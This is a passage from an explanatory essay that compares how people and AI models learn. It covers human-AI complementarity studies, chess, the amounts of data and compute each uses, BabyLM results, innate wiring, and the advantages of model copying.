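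*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why gains are hard to find. On a broad set of questions about knowledge, long texts and deception, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. These figures imply that the reverse was true on about 28%. Choosing the right side in every disagreement would raise the score to nearly 78%, but always siding with the people would lose about three right answers for each mistake corrected.

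Xu and colleagues had software choose between the human and model answers by comparing how confident each was. This raised the score only to 69.3%, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. They also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least sure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, but mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. They did not become reliably better at catching its errors. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and stronger models make fewer errors for people to catch.

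### Tools that work through groups

The most powerful mental tools have mostly improved what groups can do. Writing, for example, lets people build on the arguments of someone who died centuries ago. It also lets strangers check those arguments, which is much harder when the only copy is in someone's memory.

Division of labour lets a group complete a mental task that none of its members could manage alone, without anyone having to become more intelligent. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge set of mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a slightly larger group worked out the starting values, and several dozen people did the rest using only addition and subtraction.

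In science, researchers write down their results, specialise, and test one another's claims. A biologist can rely on a statistical method without being able to derive it, because others have checked the derivation.

A tool that helps each individual doesn't necessarily help the group as much. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that writers who received story ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories were more alike. Researchers who all follow the same AI's suggestions could duplicate each other's work, much as copies of one model do.

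### The burden of knowledge

As knowledge accumulates, researchers also have more to learn before they can add to their field. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the "burden of knowledge" in a 2009 paper. Researchers can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, but narrow specialists need larger teams to solve problems that cross several fields.

Jones found signs of both responses. The age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors began to produce important work rose from about 23 to about 31 over the twentieth century. For someone who works until 65, an eight-year delay removes nearly a fifth of a career, and Jones did not find that people made up for it by being more productive later in life. In a 2007 study, Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi found that the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper grew from 1.9 to 3.5 between 1955 and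 2000.

These trends could have other causes. Even if there is no more to learn, competition for jobs can lengthen training and expensive equipment can enlarge teams. Jones's theory also predicts that, at any one time, inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge should specialise more and work in larger teams. Patent records fit this prediction, which helps to distinguish the theory from the other explanations.

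AI could reduce how much a chemist has to learn by giving her the statistics she needs without a two-year course. But she may then be unable to tell whether the statistics are wrong. Shen and Tamkin found the same weakness in programmers who let AI write their code.

### When the person becomes the limit

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that eventually surpassed them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their method of choosing which program to trust in each kind of position.

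This advantage shrank as chess programs improved. Suppose a program makes a mistake on 5% of its moves. A player who overrules it on one move in 20, and is right half the time, breaks even. If the program improves until it makes a mistake on only one move in a thousand, and the player still overrules it as often, the player will spoil at least 49 good moves for every mistake corrected. The best programs are now rated roughly 700 points above any person, though on a separate scale. By the usual formula, a player that far behind should score less than 2% of the possible points. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, almost every game now ends in a draw, so the person can make little difference.

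People can still learn from a machine when their help no longer improves its performance. Chess grandmasters, for example, prepare with programs and then play without them. Wu and colleagues cite a chess experiment in which the effect of AI help depended on whether the AI told players what to do or directed their attention.

In other work, a person can slow down a human-machine team even while they are still more skilled than the machine. If an AI writes a piece of software in five minutes and a programmer takes 30 minutes to check it, an AI ten times as fast reduces the total only from 35 minutes to 30.5. The programmer could save more time by checking less, but that is safe only if the AI's mistakes are rare or easy to fix.

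People are also unusually easy to replace in chess, because the board shows everything relevant and the rules define winning. A shop manager may know that the road outside will close next week, or that the owner would rather lose some sales than throw away food. Until someone gives the machine that information, the manager can improve the machine's decisions, even if the machine is better at every calculation.

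## Training a model and educating a person: where the comparison holds

Chess programs overtook grandmasters without learning the game the way grandmasters do, so similar skill is weak evidence of similar learning. Writers on AI still compare training to schooling, parameter count to brain size, and a model's reasoning time to human deliberation. The clearest difference is in how much text models and people need to learn.

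### How much text a person needs

In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day, that comes to roughly 210 million words by the age of 18. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If a word counts as one token, 10 trillion tokens is about 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is about 500,000 times. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, which would require about 200 trillion tokens.

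People also differ widely in how much language they take in. Frank (2023) estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, and that keen readers add about 10 million words a year.

| Person at 20 | Words heard or read | Ratio for a model with 10 trillion tokens | Ratio for 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
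| Heard little speech and did not read | 30 million | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| Patel's estimate | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Heard a lot of speech and read a lot | 400 million | 25,000 | 250,000 |

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats such ratios as accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because web text differs from speech addressed to a child.

The ratios also don't account for how much each learner ends up knowing. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on law, chemistry and programming, while most people learn one or two languages and one occupation. If a model knew as much as a thousand specialists, it might be fairer to compare its training data with the 200 billion words they heard and read between them, and the ratios would fall to between 50 and 500. That comparison favors the model, because the specialists mostly heard the same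 everyday language.

### How much computation each uses

For computation, the usual starting point is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. It estimates how many operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. One of its methods estimates the computation needed to imitate the brain's working parts. For example, if 100 trillion connections between nerve cells (synapses) each carry one signal a second, and imitating a signal takes ten operations, the total is 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second.

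Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, which gives these totals:

| FLOP per second | Total over 20 years | How many times larger a 10²⁶ FLOP training run is |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 16,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 160 |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 |

These multiples are somewhat high for most of 2026's Claude models, which took less compute than that. Carlsmith gives a probability below 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP a second. If it did, a person would use thousands of times more computation than the model.

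People have a much clearer advantage over models in data than in compute. The central estimate of a person's total compute almost equals the compute used to train Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, but Chinchilla was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 7,000 times as many as a person receives.

Dividing the central total by 200 million words gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations for each word a person reads or hears. A model that spends 10²⁶ FLOP on 18 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10¹² per token, roughly 500 times less. The comparison is loose because most of the brain's activity has nothing to do with words, but people may learn more from a sentence partly because they spend more computation on it. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect on a small scale, using extra compute to get as much from a fixed amount of text as would otherwise take about five times as much text.

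### Would a much larger model need less text?

The brain's 100 trillion synapses outnumber the parameters of any known model. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion. If a synapse works like a parameter, people may need little text because their networks are so large.

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, even an infinitely large model would need about a seventh as much text as a model with the best split of compute between parameters and text needs to reach the same loss. Going from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would cut the text needed only about fourfold. A sevenfold saving would reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 7,000-fold.

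This result holds only for a model with the best split between parameters and data, but many developers now train smaller models on far more text. Training a model with 91 billion parameters on 180 trillion tokens also takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. Its parameter penalty is about six times its data penalty, so extra parameters can reduce its loss much more. An infinitely large model could reach the same loss with just under a trillion tokens, about 190 times fewer. That is still almost 5,000 times as many as a person hears and reads.

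This assumes that the formula holds far outside the range in which researchers tested it, which covered models with up to about 16 billion parameters and training sets of at least 5 billion tokens. At 200 million tokens, the refitted formula gives a loss of 3.7 for an infinitely large model. Kim and colleagues trained on that amount of web text and extrapolated a loss of 3.4 for a single infinitely large model. The two losses come from different text and tokenizers, but both are far above Chinchilla's 1.97.

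Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. That may be right, but loss is an odd measure of what people are good at. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. A person can hold a sensible conversation without a low loss, so we can't use the formula to work out how much text a learner needs to reason well.

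### Models trained on a child's supply of words

A more direct test is to give a model as many words as a child gets. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that they chose the larger limit because children hear two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12.

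The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the top model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. The pooled judgements of 20 people score 96%, and a single person scores around 90%.

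Models can therefore learn much of English grammar from a child's supply of words. The winners of the first challenge outscored Llama 2 on the challenge's own tests, although Llama 2 was trained on trillions of words. The gap for basic grammar is far smaller than 50,000-fold, so most of a leading model's text must go toward learning something else.

Rarer constructions are harder. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who had only learned to move the first "is" would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children master such grammar by about age five, after perhaps 50 million words. In the tests that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words did barely better than chance at forming questions, and more text didn't help.

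The models also had an advantage over the children because they usually went through their text several times. Ten passes over 100 million words give a model a billion words of training. Linguists have long argued over whether children could learn grammar without inborn rules specific to language. Bazin and colleagues think these results don't settle the question, since a different general-purpose learner might still succeed.

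The most important ability these small models lack is learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that 100 million words were too few for this ability to develop reliably. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism behind it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least ten times as much language as most people encounter by age 20.

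### Teaching methods that do not carry over

The competition also tests how far training resembles schooling. Many entrants ordered their training text from easy to hard, as schools do, judging difficulty by sentence length or variety of vocabulary. Warstadt and colleagues report that these attempts were largely unsuccessful. The third challenge had the same outcome, and changes to the network or the training objective worked better. Ordering can matter when it depends on what is currently hard for the model, although this is more like a tutor choosing exercises for a student than a school following a set curriculum.

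Parents simplify their speech for small children, but the evidence is mixed on whether language models learn better from transcribed speech than from Wikipedia. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words from transcripts of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on that much Wikipedia. In a different study, models trained on a mixture that was mostly transcribed spech did better than models trained on Wikipedia.

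Personal feedback did no better in the third challenge, which let a larger model correct or grade a small model's writing. Models trained this way generally scored below those trained only on text, whereas tutoring clearly benefits pupils on average. However, these models were tiny, and reinforcement learning on graded attempts has greatly improved large ones. A model may need to be fairly capable before correction helps it more than additional text does.

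### Does evolution count as pretraining?

A new model starts with random parameters, without the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped a newborn's brain. Perhaps the trillions of tokens it trains on merely make up for that.

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring. For example, a colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, which gives them a head start in learning to recognise particular people.

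The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that a full list of the connections in the human cortex would need 100,000 to a million times more information than the genome holds. Genes must therefore carry rules for wiring the brain, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours".

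Short rules can encode a lot of skill. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network of about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, together with a second network, the "genome", of about 2,000 parameters that generated the first one's connections. The generated network recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. When they shrank the genome to less than a thousandth of the first network's size, the score before training was still 79%.

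So the size of the genome doesn't rule out a lot of inherited knowledge, though the cortex would need compression at least a hundred times stronger than any in these experiments. In a harder experiment with photographs, the inherited wiring gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster afterwards. A genome trained on digits did not help with pictures of clothes.

Writing is only about 5,000 years old and programming less than a century, so evolution can't have built in much about either. Yet people learn to read in a few years and to program in a few more. Whatever they inherit must be general enough to help with tasks their ancestors never met. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested to Patel that evolution supplied many separate training goals, which different parts of the brain pursue at different stages of development. Pretraining, by contrast, gives a model the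 single goal of predicting the next token. Such a set of goals could fit into a small genome and would explain how people learn quickly without inheriting much knowledge.

### Sight, sound and touch

Words are also a small part of what a child takes in. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has already received far more data than a language model. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres in total. If each fibre carries ten bytes a second, they would deliver about 10¹⁵ bytes in 16,000 waking hours, roughly 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes in ten trillion tokens of text.

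The result depends heavily on how one counts the data. A 2006 study estimated that a human eye sends about ten million bits a second to the brain, which cuts LeCun's ratio to about seven. Much of that data is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Patel converts a childhood of sensory experience into tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean the models receive about a thousand times as much data as a child.

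People born blind or deaf lack a large part of this data and are just as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading may also get far fewer than 200 million words. The intelligence of blind people is good evidence that vision isn't the main explanation for human learning. It is weaker evidence about experience in general, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears a cup break when it falls.

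Adding pictures has not made models learn much faster either. According to the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, training on several kinds of data has brought no major change in scaling exponents. Charpentier and colleagues report that small models remain difficult to train on images and text together, although the competition's fixed image processing may be part of the reason. Neither result covers a model that acts in the world and sees the consequences, as a child does.

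### Learning within a prompt

A trained model can learn quickly from its prompt. If a user pastes in the manual for an unfamiliar programming library, the model can often use the library straight away. Perhaps pretraining should therefore be compared with evolution and childhood together, and reading a prompt with an adult's learning.

Adults also depend on what they already know. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple computer game and then disguised its objects, so players could no longer recognise ladders, keys or spikes. The time to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20. Much of the players' apparent speed at learning the original game came from knowledge they already had.

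*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) treats language models' need for trillions of words as evidence that they lack the human tendency to favour certain solutions over others. It adds that recent models challenge this view, because a network trained on a huge variety of tasks has in effect learned how to learn and can behave as if it had that tendency.

Patel objects that a gap remains even after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn one more programming language, but developers pay hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would do the exercise once or twice. Models could learn from prompts and still need this much training if a prompt is enough for a first competent attempt and the training makes the skill reliable.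 A model also loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it.

### Brain size and parameters

A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, covering more than 8,000 people, found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Volume therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has an expected IQ of 103.6.

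This is only weak evidence against pairing brain size with parameters, because people's brains differ very little in size. One standard deviation is roughly 10% of the average volume. In the Chinchilla law, 10% more parameters reduce the part of the loss that depends on parameter count by only about 3%, so anyone who compared models within such a narrow range would also conclude that size hardly mattered. Developers see large effects because they compare models whose sizes differ by factors of ten or a thousand. Differences between species are a little more informative, but the evidence is mixed. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but elephants have larger brains than people.

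The pairing fails more clearly when it comes to increasing size. A developer can build a network ten times as large, but brain size is constrained because an adult's skull has a fixed size, a baby's head must fit through the birth canal, and the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. The brain is very energy-efficient. It runs on about 20 watts, compared with up to 700 for an H100 chip, yet by Carlsmith's central estimate the two perform about the same number of operations a second.

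Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes other physical differences. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs billions of cycles in that time. Signals travel along nerves at no more than about 120 metres a second. The brain makes up for this by carrying out an enormous number of operations at once, as AI chips also do.

### Copies and generations

A model's skills are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run another copy, whereas a teacher can't hand 30 years of experience to a new colleague. Kaj Sotala listed this ease of copying among the advantages of digital minds in 2012, and Nick Bostrom did the same in 2014.

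A model learns less efficiently than a person, but one training run serves every copy of it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 trillion tokens and then runs a million copies at once. That is 100 million tokens of training per copy, half of what one person hears and reads. The energy used in training is also shared. H100s running at 40% of top speed would need about 49 gigawatt-hours for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while a human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. The run therefore uses as much energy as about 14,000 brains do over that time, which is little for a model with millions of users, although running each copy takes additional energy.

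Copies of a model also share its faults, so a flaw in training reaches every customer on the same day, whereas a badly educated accountant causes trouble for one firm.

Model generations are also shorter than human ones by a similar margin. A human generation takes 25 to 30 years, and Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026. Developers can compare two training methods within days and use the better one in their next model. When Britain raised its school-leaving age in 1972, researchers had to wait more than four decades to look for lasting effects on the brain. Even if people learn thousands of times more from each word than models do, those who design education get far fewer chances to improve it.

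### What people still do better

People keep learning at work. A new employee finds out in the first month which colleague to ask and which customer pays late, and is better at the job a year later. A model's parameters, by contrast, stay fixed while people use it. Updating them for every customer would be expensive, and training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

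Developers work around this by letting agents keep notes or reread a project's history. Such an agent resembles Otto with his notebook. It can look up whether the customer pays late, but the note won't change its judgement about a similar customer unless the agent reads the note and makes the connection.

In METR's timings, engineers who knew a project were about ten times as fast as outside professionals. This comparison between people measures the value of job experience, but not how much of that experience an agent with good notes could recover. OpenAI's agents still fail at about half of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks, though they are improving quickly.

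Humans also used to benefit more than AI from longer deliberation. In a 2024 METR study of AI research tasks, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. The models of that time soon ran out of useful ideas. Today's models may not have this limit, since Claude Opus 5.5 has beaten the best of 24 experts at choosing experiments.

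People need fewer examples than models do, which matters most where examples are scarce. Patel thinks developers can do without human efficiency mainly because most office tasks are common, so developers can train models for them in advance. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times more data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, but every car in a fleet can use what the system has learned. If developers made learning on the job work, agents could share that learning too. Ten thousand agents could each spend a day in a different office and share what they had learned by the next morning, if their customers allowed it.
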